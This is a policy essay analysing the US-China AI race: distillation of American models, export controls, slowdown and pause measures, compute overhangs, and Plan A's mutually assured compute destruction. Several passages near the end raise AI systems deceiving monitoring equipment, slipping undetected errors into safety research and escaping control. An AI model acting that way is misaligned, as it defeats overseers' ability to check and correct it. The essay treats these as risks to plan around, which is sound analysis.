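ChinaTalk uses the word "drafting" for everything a trailing AI developer gains by following a leader. The term comes from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind and can keep pace with less effort.

The best-known route is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. One small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Chinese companies also distill American models. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had caught three of them using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five companies in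 five months.

A follower can also skip failed experiments by adopting methods that a leader has already shown to work. It can buy datasets and training tasks far more cheaply months after American companies have paid a premium to get them new. It gets other ideas from published research, gossip or theft.

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies. The estimate starts from work by IFP. The top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation lets Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months, and ChinaTalk adds a little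 for the other ways they follow American companies.

The share that comes from distillation is the least certain part. IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments, in which small models learned from a much better one. A model that is already close to the frontier might gain less. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that companies use distilled data mostly to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the big gains. Beren adds that Chinese companies could pay experts at home to write similar data, and that they distill mainly because it is cheaper. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the effect of the campaigns that Anthropic exposed as very mixed.

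America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* cites the steady gap between American and Chinese models as evidence that China's progress depends heavily on America's. A steady gap would fit a cycle in which Chinese developers copy each American model and release an equivalent a few months later. But the gap would also be steady if both countries' computing power had grown at about the same rate.

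### If the US limits research

Suppose the US limits research so that American companies advance at half their old speed. This would take a cut of about 60% in research compute, by the estimates given earlier. Suppose also that the American lead is 6 months at the start, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. If China would need a year to make up those 6 months while the US stood still, then half of China's present speed comes from its own efforts and half from following the US. With American companies at half speed, following would contribute half as much, so China would advance at three-quarters of its present speed.

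| Time since the limit began | If China keeps its full speed | If half its speed comes from following |
|---|---|---|
| Start | US leads by 6 months | US leads by 6 months |
| 6 months | US leads by 3 months | US leads by 4.5 months |
| 12 months | level | US leads by 3 months |
| 24 months | China leads by 6 months | level |

The leads are measured in months of progress at the old American speed. In the right-hand column, China takes twice as long to catch up. It would then have nobody to follow, so it would fall back to half speed and stay roughly level with the slowed American companies.

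This may underestimate China's speed in the first months. Chinese companies could still distill American models that were already on sale, and a slow-moving frontier is easier to copy. In the worst case, they would keep nearly their full speed until they caught up after about a year, though overtaking American companies would still be harder than catching up.

The relation between computing power and the lead gives a second estimate. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out to 3.25 months per doubling. The table assumes that this relation continues to hold, that American and Chinese companies have been using similar shares of their chips for research, and that drafting always halves the lead.

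| Cut in American research compute | Remaining American advantage | Lead without drafting | Lead with drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 50% | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 75% | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 90% | 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

The lead would shrink towards these values over time and then stay there, since American companies would still have more chips. A 60% cut would leave a lead of about 4.4 months, which is a more optimistic estimate than the timeline's. This estimate fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on research would shrink the US lead considerably but probably not eliminate it. The timeline fits that conclusion only if the limit lasts less than two years. The AI Futures Project's strict minimums amount to a cut of about 85% and would leave a lead of only about two months.

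### If American companies hold back finished models

A longer wait before release has a different effect, because research inside the companies continues as fast as before. Suppose that an American company finishes a model in January 2027 that it would normally release in March, and that Chinese companies match American releases seven months later.

| | Normal release | Six-month hold, China needs released models | Six-month hold, China doesn't need them |
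|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | March 2027 | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| Chinese equivalent | October 2027 | April 2028 | October 2027 |
| Lag behind internal models | 9 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| Lag behind public models | 7 months | 7 months | 1 month |

If Chinese companies depend on released American models, the hold delays them by six months and the true gap widens. April 2028 is also about when China could build such a model unaided, according to ChinaTalk's figures, so a longer hold would add little to the gap. If Chinese companies don't depend on American models at all, the true gap stays at nine months, but Chinese models would be almost as good as the best American ones on sale. ChinaTalk expects an outcome closer to the first.

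The US can't lose its technical lead just by holding back releases, unless lost sales eventually slow American research or spies steal the unreleased models.

### How China might keep its speed

China could depend less on copying US labs by the time a slowdown began. In July, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI staff from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argued that copying Claude would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but hardly ever get ahead. He admitted that the ban was making ByteDance fall behind, but the company has other income and can afford to wait.

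American companies are also pushing Chinese developers to rely less on American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow before any slowdown. But the lead would then shrink faster during a US slowdown, because Chinese developers who had already lost access to American models would be slowed less by it.

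China could also concentrate its computing power in fewer projects. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that progress depends on how many chips a single project has, and that China could catch up or take the lead if it concentrated its chips better than the US. On the scale used above, a merger that quadrupled the computing power of the best Chinese project would be worth 6.5 months before drafting, as much as IFP attributes to distillation.

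During takeoff, the most important ability to copy is programming. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February, and it focused on coding by AI agents. Anthropic can hide a model's reasoning, but developers still see the code the model writes and the tools it uses, and they can test which code works. A Chinese company that had copied an Automated Coder could use it to speed up its own research even after American progress slowed. Researchers at Chinese companies doubt this would be easy, because AI that builds its own successors may need infrastructure that distillers never developed.

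### Export controls as a source of slack

The US can also lengthen its lead by limiting China's supply of chips. American companies make about 50 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, according to 80,000 Hours, which expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines and makes too little of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has started making one type of this memory, but only a fifth of that output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

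Until November, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy. Under a new rule, anyone who supplies chips to a foreign data center needs a license if the center gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. For every 10% of this rented computing power that the rule blocks, China's supply for frontier training would fall behind by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so blocking half would put it more than five months behind.

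According to IFP's figures, rented chips make up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost both completely, the American advantage in computing power would grow from 16 times to nearly 30. This would add about 2.7 months to the US lead without drafting, and half that with it. Those are months of computing power, and the gain in capability would probably be smaller. The added lead would make up for part of a moderate American slowdown, but not for a long pause.

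Early signs suggest that the pressure is working. Zhipu has missed the expected November release of its GLM-5.5 model, and the new rule could push it into 2027, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, its major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that China's gap with the US might widen to nine months. The limits on chips and the crackdown on distillation came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

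The rule also has loopholes. It exempts chips used only to recommend content, and ByteDance could claim that exemption. ByteDance is probably the customer that provides 69% of the revenue of the company running the two largest sites in Malaysia's main cluster. Chinese technology giants also have large stockpiles of chips, and middlemen might rent chips to them in other countries.

### Slowing down while improving security

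A lead also disappears if someone steals the leading model. Federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying over 1,000 confidential files on the company's AI chips and supercomputers between May 2022 and May 2023. He pleaded not guilty. Google didn't detect unauthorized uploads until December 2023, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*.

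The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep a determined government from stealing their AI, so China might get superhuman AI right after they build it. It argues that slowing down while rushing to improve security could therefore give the US a larger lead at the most dangerous capability levels. For example, if American companies raced at full speed and built superhuman AI in January 2029, and spies stole it a month later, the US lead at that level would be one month. If the companies instead took an extra year to secure their systems, China might have to build its own version and finish three months after them. The slowdown would have reduced the US lead in ordinary capabilities but tripled it at the superhuman level.

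This works only if good security arrives before China catches up, and nobody has shown that a year would be enough. Security would have to protect the methods as well as the finished model, because China could use stolen methods to build its own. It is also a mistake to count theft as making the two countries equal, because a country with far fewer chips could run far fewer copies of a stolen model for research.

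### How large a lead is enough?

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, says the US is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Dmitri Alperovitch predicts in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* that whoever has the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win the 21st century as well as the AI race. Someone who believes this can accept that drafting matters and still oppose any slowdown, because the estimates may be wrong. If the real lead is four months and China keeps its full speed, halving the American speed would erase the lead in eight months. If takeoff has begun, each of those months could also matter far more than a month does now.

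The AI Futures Project replies that the US could speed up again if China got too close. That is a safeguard, but only if the government notices early and lifts the limits quickly. Suppose it decides to lift them when the lead falls to three months, then takes three more months to confirm the figure and act. With China at full speed and American companies at half speed, the lead would be down to 1.5 months by the time the companies returned to full speed. A slowdown without an agreement would therefore have to be moderate or short, and probably couldn't gain much more than a year.

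Concern for the US lead should also count against selling chips to China. But 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in government. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips in their own data centers in Southeast Asia, which would have added about as much computing power as China rents in total. The Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them.

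Qian doubts that any lead over China would satisfy the people who want a bigger one before slowing down. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that tighter export controls and less distillation would make them more comfortable with a slowdown. When she asked how big a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the fear persists because people also count China's strengths in talent, electricity and data, but she doesn't think these would matter much during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but it can't turn the extra power into computing without more advanced chips. And of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

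Qian is right that "get ahead first" can postpone a slowdown forever, especially since one way to get further ahead is to let AI improve itself faster. But she doesn't show that the current US lead is large enough for a slowdown. A government could address both concerns by setting thresholds in advance, for example by tightening limits when the measured lead is above nine months and loosening them when it falls below four. The measurement would have to include unreleased American models and allow for Chinese models that the government couldn't see.

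## What happens when limits are lifted

Most limits on AI would eventually end. A law might expire, a treaty might collapse, or a government might decide that the danger had passed. By then companies would have more chips, more money and better methods than when the limit began. This unused capacity is called an overhang. Critics of slowdowns argue that companies would use it all at once, so AI would advance faster than if nobody had slowed it.

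The overhang argument has three premises: the limit ends suddenly, the inputs to AI research keep growing while it lasts, and companies can quickly turn those inputs into capability. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* examines these premises for a cap on training compute, the type of rule most likely to create an overhang, and concludes that the usual version of the argument is far too strong.

### Chips, methods and finished models

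A hardware overhang consists of chips that companies have but aren't allowed to use to improve AI. An algorithm overhang consists of methods that researchers know but can't yet apply. A deployment overhang consists of finished models that researchers or customers aren't yet allowed to use. Each slowdown measure builds up a different mix of these overhangs.

| Measure | Chips | Methods | Finished models |
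|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on single training runs | yes | only those that need bigger runs | no |
| Cap on research compute | yes | few, since companies run fewer experiments | no |
| Full pause | yes | yes | no |
| Waiting period before research use | no | no | yes, for researchers |
| Delay before release | no | no | yes, for customers |
| Limit on chip supply | no | only those that need more chips | no |

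An external-inference minimum can lead to a larger hardware overhang than a plain cap on research compute, because it protects the revenue that pays for new chips. A company would use those chips to serve customers while the rule was in force, but could move most of them to research once it ended.

A deployment overhang can also be large. In the earlier example of a fast company under a nine-month waiting period, dropping the rule at the end would speed up research more than threefold without any new training.

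Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. A commenter on the AI Impacts post guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and that about eight are enough to run it. On those figures, the training chips could run about 1,250 copies as soon as training finished. If chips pile up during a limit, a company could run more AI workers afterwards.

### How limits end

AI Impacts considers a sudden end to limits plausible but far from inevitable. A government might let a law expire or repeal it for fear of a foreign rival, or a court might strike it down. Companies might also find a way to evade it. If none of this happens, the limit still applies, so it doesn't matter what companies could do without it.

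*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* gives a reason to worry about an overhang even while a limit holds. As chips and methods improve, the forbidden level of capability becomes cheaper to reach, so more companies and countries can reach it, and each has more to gain by breaking the rule. A growing overhang can therefore cause the limit to end suddenly, which is what makes the overhang dangerous.

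### Whether the inputs keep growing

During a six-month pause, chip designers and AI researchers would keep working much as before, so the same budget would buy a more capable model at the end of the pause than at the start. This might persuade investors to increase that budget.

If a limit lasted many years, companies that couldn't use more chips for research might buy fewer. Chipmakers learn by producing and save money by producing at scale, so lower demand would slow improvements in chips. The overhang would still grow, but more slowly each year.

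Unspent money can also build up under a cap. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, describes a period in which developers keep raising their spending on training runs, and a later one in which they already spend as much as they are willing to and runs grow mainly because computing power gets cheaper. So a cap that starts in the first period holds back spending as well as gains from better hardware, while a later cap mostly holds back the hardware gains.

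### Whether companies can catch up

AI Impacts compares two simple possibilities for what happens after a pause. In one, a company quickly reaches the level it would have reached without the pause. In the other, it resumes at its old speed and stays behind by the length of the pause. AI Impacts thinks the outcome would fall somewhere between these, but doesn't know where, and doubts that history offers a good comparison.

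Two common objections to pausing are that AI progress will jump when the pause ends and that a leader that pauses alone will lose its lead. Both can't hold at full strength, because they depend on opposite assumptions about how much companies catch up afterwards. If companies catch up completely to where they would have been, progress jumps, but a leader that paused alone gets its lead back. If they resume at the old speed, the leader loses its lead, but there is no jump.

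There are good reasons to doubt that companies would catch up completely. A company learns from each large training run how to do the next, so a run of 10²⁸ operations would probably go better if the company had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Better models also speed up research, bring in revenue, attract staff and produce useful data, and a company loses some of these benefits while its models aren't improving.

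### A two-year cap

Suppose the stock of AI chips doubles every year and, without a cap, the largest training run uses a constant share of it. A government then caps runs at their present size for two years. The table shows the size of the largest run if companies can use the extra chips as soon as the cap ends.

| Time since the cap began | No cap | Sudden release | Gradual release | Cap plus slower chip growth |
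|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years, before release | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years, after release | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 years | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 years | 16 | 16 | 16 | 8 |

With gradual release, the permitted size doubles every six months after the second year. In the last column, the government also halves the chip stock's growth rate during the cap, so the stock doubles once instead of twice.

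If the cap is lifted suddenly, training runs can grow fourfold at once, which would add about 9 points on the Epoch index at 4.5 points per doubling. In a normal year, twice the chips and three times the efficiency would together add about 12 points, or one a month. If the first big run takes three months, capability rises by 12 points in that time, the 9 from the larger run plus the usual 3, which is four times the normal speed. After that, training runs are the same size as they would have been without the cap.

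If the limits are lifted gradually, training runs reach the same size by the fourth year, but progress is only about 40% faster than normal during the two years of catch-up. Slower chip growth halves the jump and leaves training runs a year behind the original schedule.

Better methods don't add to the jump in this example, because companies could use them in permitted runs all along. Under a full pause, companies couldn't use them until the pause ended, so they would add to the jump. If efficiency still tripled every year, the jump after two years would be 36-fold, or about 23 points. That is an upper limit, since researchers would have had few chances to test their ideas.

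If a cap on training runs is lifted after two years, it is fairly plausible that companies would catch up completely, because a fourfold increase is no bigger than steps they have taken before. After ten years of the same cap, the gap would be about a thousandfold, and no company would have experience with runs anywhere near the new size. Larger overhangs are therefore harder to use quickly.

Extra chips matter more once AI does most of the research, because they speed up the search for better methods as well as allowing a larger next training run. Suppose companies pause for a year at the start of a takeoff that would otherwise last 18 months, and their chips double during the pause. Based on the earlier relation between research compute and speed, takeoff would go about 1.7 times as fast and last ten and a half months. The pause would delay its end by only four and a half months. This assumes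 that companies put all the new chips into research when the pause ends.

### What the pauses of 2026 can show

The training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic were too short to test this. If chips double every year, six weeks adds about 8% to the stock, which corresponds to half a point on the Epoch index, too little to distinguish from the ordinary differences between models. Research also continued during the delays. In addition, a company that pauses alone can catch up by copying rivals that didn't pause, which it couldn't do if everyone had paused.

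The delays do show that a company can pause a very large run for weeks and then go ahead with it. Evaluators could learn a little more from Anthropic's January run by comparing the finished model with the company's forecasts for a November start and estimating how much of the lost time the company had recovered. A single case would still be weak evidence about the effects of a pause of a year or more.

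### The backfire model

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* argues that pausing work on better methods could raise the top speed of a later takeoff. It treats capability as the product of three things: money spent on training, computing power per dollar, and software efficiency (capability per unit of computing power). Each can improve only by a fixed amount, which research and investment gradually use up. Takeoff begins when capability reaches a set level.

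If spending contributes ten times more by that point, chips and methods need to contribute ten times less. More of their possible improvement then remains for AI researchers to find during takeoff. The speed at the start of takeoff is:

speed = sum of (improvement remaining × share used up per year)

The sum covers money, hardware and software. Software matters most because it has the most room for improvement and AI researchers can use up that room fastest. New supercomputers take months to build, whereas a better method can spread as soon as someone finds it.

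The number of AI copies doing research also depends on spending. If a company spends 100 times as much on training, it trains a model 10 times as large on 10 times as much data. If training takes the same time, the computers used for it can then run 10 times as many copies of the model. Copies partly duplicate one another's work, so 10 times as many are assumed to do only about 3.2 times as much research. The speed of research on methods is therefore proportional to the fourth root of training spending.

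The simulation tests faster investment rather than a pause. When companies use up the possible growth in spending three times as fast before takeoff, the top speed rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year, or from a tenfold gain every two weeks to one every week. The post presents these figures as illustrative. Its inference is that a pause would have a similar effect if it mostly held back software efficiency.

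Almost all of the increase comes from the extra AI researchers. In a version without that effect, the speed rises only from 25.5 to 28, or about 10%. So if chips for experiments were the bottleneck, extra researchers would add little and most of the backfire would disappear.

The result also depends on whether companies would reach their maximum spending before takeoff anyway. If they would, investing earlier doesn't change the top speed. A commenter objects that the model treats the room for spending to grow as fixed, when in reality it increases as the world produces more AI chips. Using that room early would then leave less for a sudden expansion later, which favors faster investment now.

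Even if the model is right, it is an argument against pausing research on methods, not against capping training runs. A cap that lasted until takeoff began would hold down spending, which should lower the top speed under the model's assumptions. The danger would return if the cap ended suddenly just before or during takeoff. The model also leaves out the benefit of extra years of safety research before a delayed takeoff.

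### Limits that rise on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to avoid lifting limits suddenly. AI Impacts suggests gradually raising a ceiling on training compute or replacing it with safety tests of each training run. Under Plan A, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same time and by the same amount, so neither gains an advantage from the increase.

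A rising limit still builds an overhang if it rises more slowly than the chip stock. If chips double every year and the limit doubles every two years, after a decade companies would have enough chips for runs 32 times the permitted size. If the rule then collapsed, the size of runs could jump. One way to avoid this is to keep raising the limit until bigger runs stop being practical, for instance because signals take too long to cross a very large cluster of chips, though nobody knows when that would happen.

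Slow schedules also need lasting agreements. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades but expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. But a fast schedule might raise the limit before safety research was ready. Officials could keep the power to delay an increase, but companies would then press them to raise the limit sooner.

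### Mutually assured compute destruction

Overhang is a bigger problem for international agreements, which could last for decades, than for a purely American slowdown, which the AI Futures Project thinks could gain at most about a year.

Under Plan A, progress in methods stops around 2030 while the chip supply keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. It assumes that each tenfold increase makes takeoff about five times as fast, which is close to the earlier estimate for the effect of a tenfold cut. A takeoff that would otherwise have lasted a year would last about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and might last a day if it broke down in 2040.

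The 2040 figure is hard to believe. It applies an estimate made for a tenfold change to a ten-thousandfold one, and some experiments take days or weeks however many chips a company has. Daniel Kokotajlo gives a milder example in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, in which work that takes a year in 2029 takes a month by 2033. But even a month would leave governments very little time to react.

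Methods would build up as well. Companies could research new algorithms if they published them, but would need permission to use the dangerous ones. A company that broke the deal could apply all the banned methods almost immediately.

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. Chips built after the deal would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. The United States would also put its new data centers in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in a country such as Canada. If one side started a secret takeoff, the other could destroy its new chips, expecting to lose its own in return. Both would be left with roughly the computing power they had before the deal. Kokotajlo wants the destruction to be costly enough that neither country would resort to it over a tariff dispute, but far enough from either homeland that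 it wouldn't start a world war.

The idea resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed as a counterpart to nuclear deterrence. In their version, a state that aggressively tries to dominate AI can expect rivals to sabotage the attempt before it succeeds. Plan A would arrange the means of destruction in advance, as part of the deal.

Forethought doubts that the threat would work. If takeoff lasted only days or weeks, noticing a violation a few days late could be too late, because the violator could copy its best model and methods elsewhere before losing its data centers. Under Plan A, companies would publish their research logs as they worked, and Kokotajlo expects rivals to spot dangerous work almost immediately. Publishing the logs wouldn't help if millions of expert AI workers had found a way to deceive the monitoring equipment.

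Destroying a cheating country's data centers also has to be fast, and that country might have disabled the shutdown codes or sent troops to defend the sites. A third power would make enforcement harder. If some of Europe's data centers were within American reach and the rest within Chinese reach, the United States could not stop a European project without China's help.

Forethought's most serious objection is that the victim might not want to retaliate. In nuclear deterrence, fear of a counterstrike stops each side from attacking. Here the same fear would stop each side from destroying the other's chips, which is what the cheat wants. Retaliation would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. By then, those factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy.

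China would have another reason to hesitate. In Plan A, it has more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040. After mutual destruction, each country would keep only what it had stored from before the deal, leaving China with about a tenth as much as the United States.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems attack data centers automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat of attack more believable, but a false alarm could wreck much of the economy before anyone could check it. It would also give AI systems control of weapons, even though the plan is meant to keep AI under human control.

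How much these flaws matter depends on how dangerous AI is without a deal. As Forethought points out, someone who thinks a normal takeoff is 99% likely to kill everyone loses little by risking a faster one. Someone who puts that risk at 10%, and expects a chip shortage to prevent a fast takeoff, has much more to lose, because Plan A would supply the missing chips.

### Limiting chips instead of methods

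Forethought leans towards reversing Plan A's order. Governments would first stop building data centers and chip factories, then let capabilities rise slowly through better methods. If the deal broke down, far fewer unused chips would then be released. *Systematically Dismantle the AI Compute Supply Chain* goes further, proposing to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

This has serious drawbacks. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* rejects limits on chip factories because they would do overwhelming damage to other industries. Secret projects could also copy the better methods. Forethought itself thinks it is probably safer to gain capability from more computing power than from new methods. With plenty of chips, developers can use large models that reason in readable text, while more efficient models might reason in a form that people can't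 follow.

Forethought argues for starting with fewer chips mainly because that choice is easier to reverse. If new methods prove too hard to make safe, governments can allow more chips later. If they build the chips first and then find that they can't reliably verify compliance with the deal, they would have to destroy very expensive data centers and factories. A limit on chip supply also can't end as suddenly as a cap on training, because chip factories are so slow to build that the missing chips would take years to arrive after a repeal.

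## Slowing early, slowing late and where the time is gained

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing down unilaterally. The government could use that year now, holding companies back while people still direct most AI research, or wait until AI systems do nearly all of that research. The better choice depends on how useful an extra month would be at each capability level, and on whether a government that chose to wait would act later.

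### Why a late month might be worth more

The AI Futures Project considers time most valuable late in takeoff, because going too fast is more dangerous then and the available AI systems are smart enough to help with alignment and governance. If AI makes safety researchers twice as productive at the start of takeoff and 16 times as productive near the end, one month near the end yields as much safety research as eight months at the start.

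A late month also lets researchers study the right systems, since tests on a weak model may not show how a much stronger one would behave. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes a related argument about "critical windows", the periods when extra time would help most. Nobody can predict exactly when these will come. A pause that comes too early freezes AI at a level where safety work has less effect and stops people from learning when the window will come. The essay therefore argues for limits that a regulator can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in.

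Westover wants to slow down immediately, but he mentions a similar argument about security. Companies might be more likely to keep out foreign spies if they first built AI good enough to help secure their systems, and then paused.

All this assumes that people can trust what the AI produces. If a model could slip errors into safety research without anyone noticing, a month late in takeoff might yield eight times as many results without making anyone safer. The company would also spend that month running a system that might escape its control. So the most valuable time may come well before the end of takeoff, when AI is already very useful but people can still check its work.

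### Why an early month might be worth more

Early in takeoff, people can still follow most of the research, and models are less able to hide sabotage. The AI Futures Project accepts that when security is weak, extra time at lower capability levels can be better, because rivals have only weaker models to steal or distill.

Early slowing also gives institutions practice. Auditors can learn to check chip records, and companies can find out which rules hinder safety work, while mistakes still do little harm. For this reason, in August everyone at the AI Futures Project wanted to try moderate slowing immediately.

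The biggest danger of waiting is that the later slowdown might never happen. The AI Futures Project points out that a government might change its mind, or that AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that the Automated Coder has arrived.

American politics makes this a serious concern. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump opposes any binding AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a slowdown, an override would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

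Support could grow, however. Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. That would make a late slowdown easier to enact, but only if AI's effects were obvious early enough in takeoff to leave time to pass a law.

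As a rough calculation, suppose a month of slowing late is worth three months early, and the government can slow development for only one year in total. Saving the whole year for later is then better than using it now only if the later slowdown has more than a one-in-three chance of happening. A short trial now might raise that chance while using up little of the year.

### Where each limit adds its time

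A constant compute share gains most of its time at lower capability levels in the AI Futures Project's simulation, while a nine-month wait slows progress more at higher levels. An invented example shows why.

Suppose five equal steps separate the Automated Coder from Top-Expert-Dominating AI. With the Automated Coder's help, a step takes eight months, and each new model doubles the speed of research. All the limits begin when the company finishes the Automated Coder. The compute limit cuts research compute by about 75%, which makes all research roughly three times slower. Under the waiting period, researchers start with an older model and work only half as fast as they would with the Automated Coder. Under the fixed ceiling, they can use the Automated Coder but nothing newer.

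| Months needed for | No limit | Constant compute share | Nine-month wait | Fixed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 8 | 24 | 12.5 | 8 |
| Step 2 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Step 3 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Step 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Step 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 8 |
| All five | 15.5 | 46.5 | 31.3 | 40 |

The compute limit makes every step take three times as long, so it adds the most time to the steps that were already slowest. It adds 31 months in all, 16 of them in the first step and only three in the last two combined. The waiting period makes the first step about 1.6 times longer and the last one 4.5 times longer, because the models that researchers may use fall further behind the newest one. The fixed ceiling adds no time at first, then more at every step.

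Westover's stopgap proposals include all three kinds of rule. One is a six-month waiting period. Another would set a fixed, fairly low ceiling by barring companies from using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. A third would limit spending on research compute to 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or to nothing.

A compute limit could produce the same path as the fixed ceiling, but only if a regulator kept tightening it. By the earlier estimate of how research compute affects speed, the company could keep all its research compute in the first step, but would have to cut it to about 41%, 17%, 7% and 3% of that amount in the next four. The last cuts would be very hard to enforce, because they would come when a research chip was worth most to the company.

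The next table shows how much safety research each rule would allow. The unit is the work that safety researchers could do in a month with the Automated Coder. The table assumes that the researchers keep enough chips for their work.

| Assumption about safety research | No limit | Constant compute share | Nine-month wait | Fixed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds it up as much as capabilities research, and safety researchers may use the newest model | 40 | 120 | 115 | 248 |
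| AI speeds it up as much, but the limits on models also apply to safety research | 40 | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| Newer models don't speed it up | 15.5 | 46.5 | 31.3 | 40 |

In the top row, the waiting period yields almost as much safety research as the compute limit, although it delays AI only half as long. This is the strongest argument for gaining time late. But if newer models don't help with safety research, only the length of the delay matters and the compute limit does best.

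The middle row shows why an exemption for safety work matters. Without one, the waiting period and the ceiling slow safety research as much as capabilities research, so the company reaches each capability level having done no more safety work than it would have without the slowdown. People outside the company would still gain time to write laws, improve their defences and adapt to new jobs.

The simulated waiting periods show a similar pattern. In the estimates Lifland reports for a wait of 60 to 90 days, roughly half the delay, between 1.5 and three months, comes after AI has fully automated AI research. This split is approximate because it comes from subtracting medians.

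The starting date of a limit matters as well as its type. According to the AI Futures Project, earlier limits do more to postpone the Automated Coder and less to lengthen takeoff. If most of the danger comes after full automation, early limits use up much of the available year on the safer period beforehand.

### The measures side by side

In this table, M marks a result from a model and R marks a conclusion from reasoning alone. "Late time" means extra time with AI that can fully automate AI research.

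| Measure | Start of takeoff | Length of takeoff | Fastest progress | Late time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant compute share, from the Automated Coder | unchanged (R) | much longer (M) | slower (M) | some, but more time comes earlier (M) |
| The same share, starting earlier | later (M) | longer, but by less (M) | slower (R) | less than with a later start (R) |
| Nine-month wait before research use | slightly later if it begins early (R) | longer (M) | much slower (M) | a larger part of the total (M) |
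| Slower growth in chip supply | later (M) | longer (R) | slower (R) | some (R) |
| Cap on single training runs | slightly later (R) | somewhat longer (R) | slower until the cap ends (R) | some, if the cap lasts (R) |
| Early pause, then full speed | later (R) | same or shorter (R) | same or faster (R) | none, or less than before (R) |
| Pause at full automation of AI research | unchanged (R) | longer (R) | same or faster afterwards (R) | much more, at one level (R) |
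| Limit on estimated risk | unchanged or later (R) | longer if assessors refuse approval (R) | slower (R) | potentially the most (R) |
| Delay before public release | nearly unchanged (R) | nearly unchanged (R) | nearly unchanged (R) | none (R) |

The measures that could add the most time late in the takeoff, a late pause and a limit on risk, have no modelled entries. Fewer chips or older AI workers are fairly easy to model, but whether an assessor would refuse to approve a profitable system, or a government would hold to a pause while a rival was catching up, is much harder.

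### How far to trust the models

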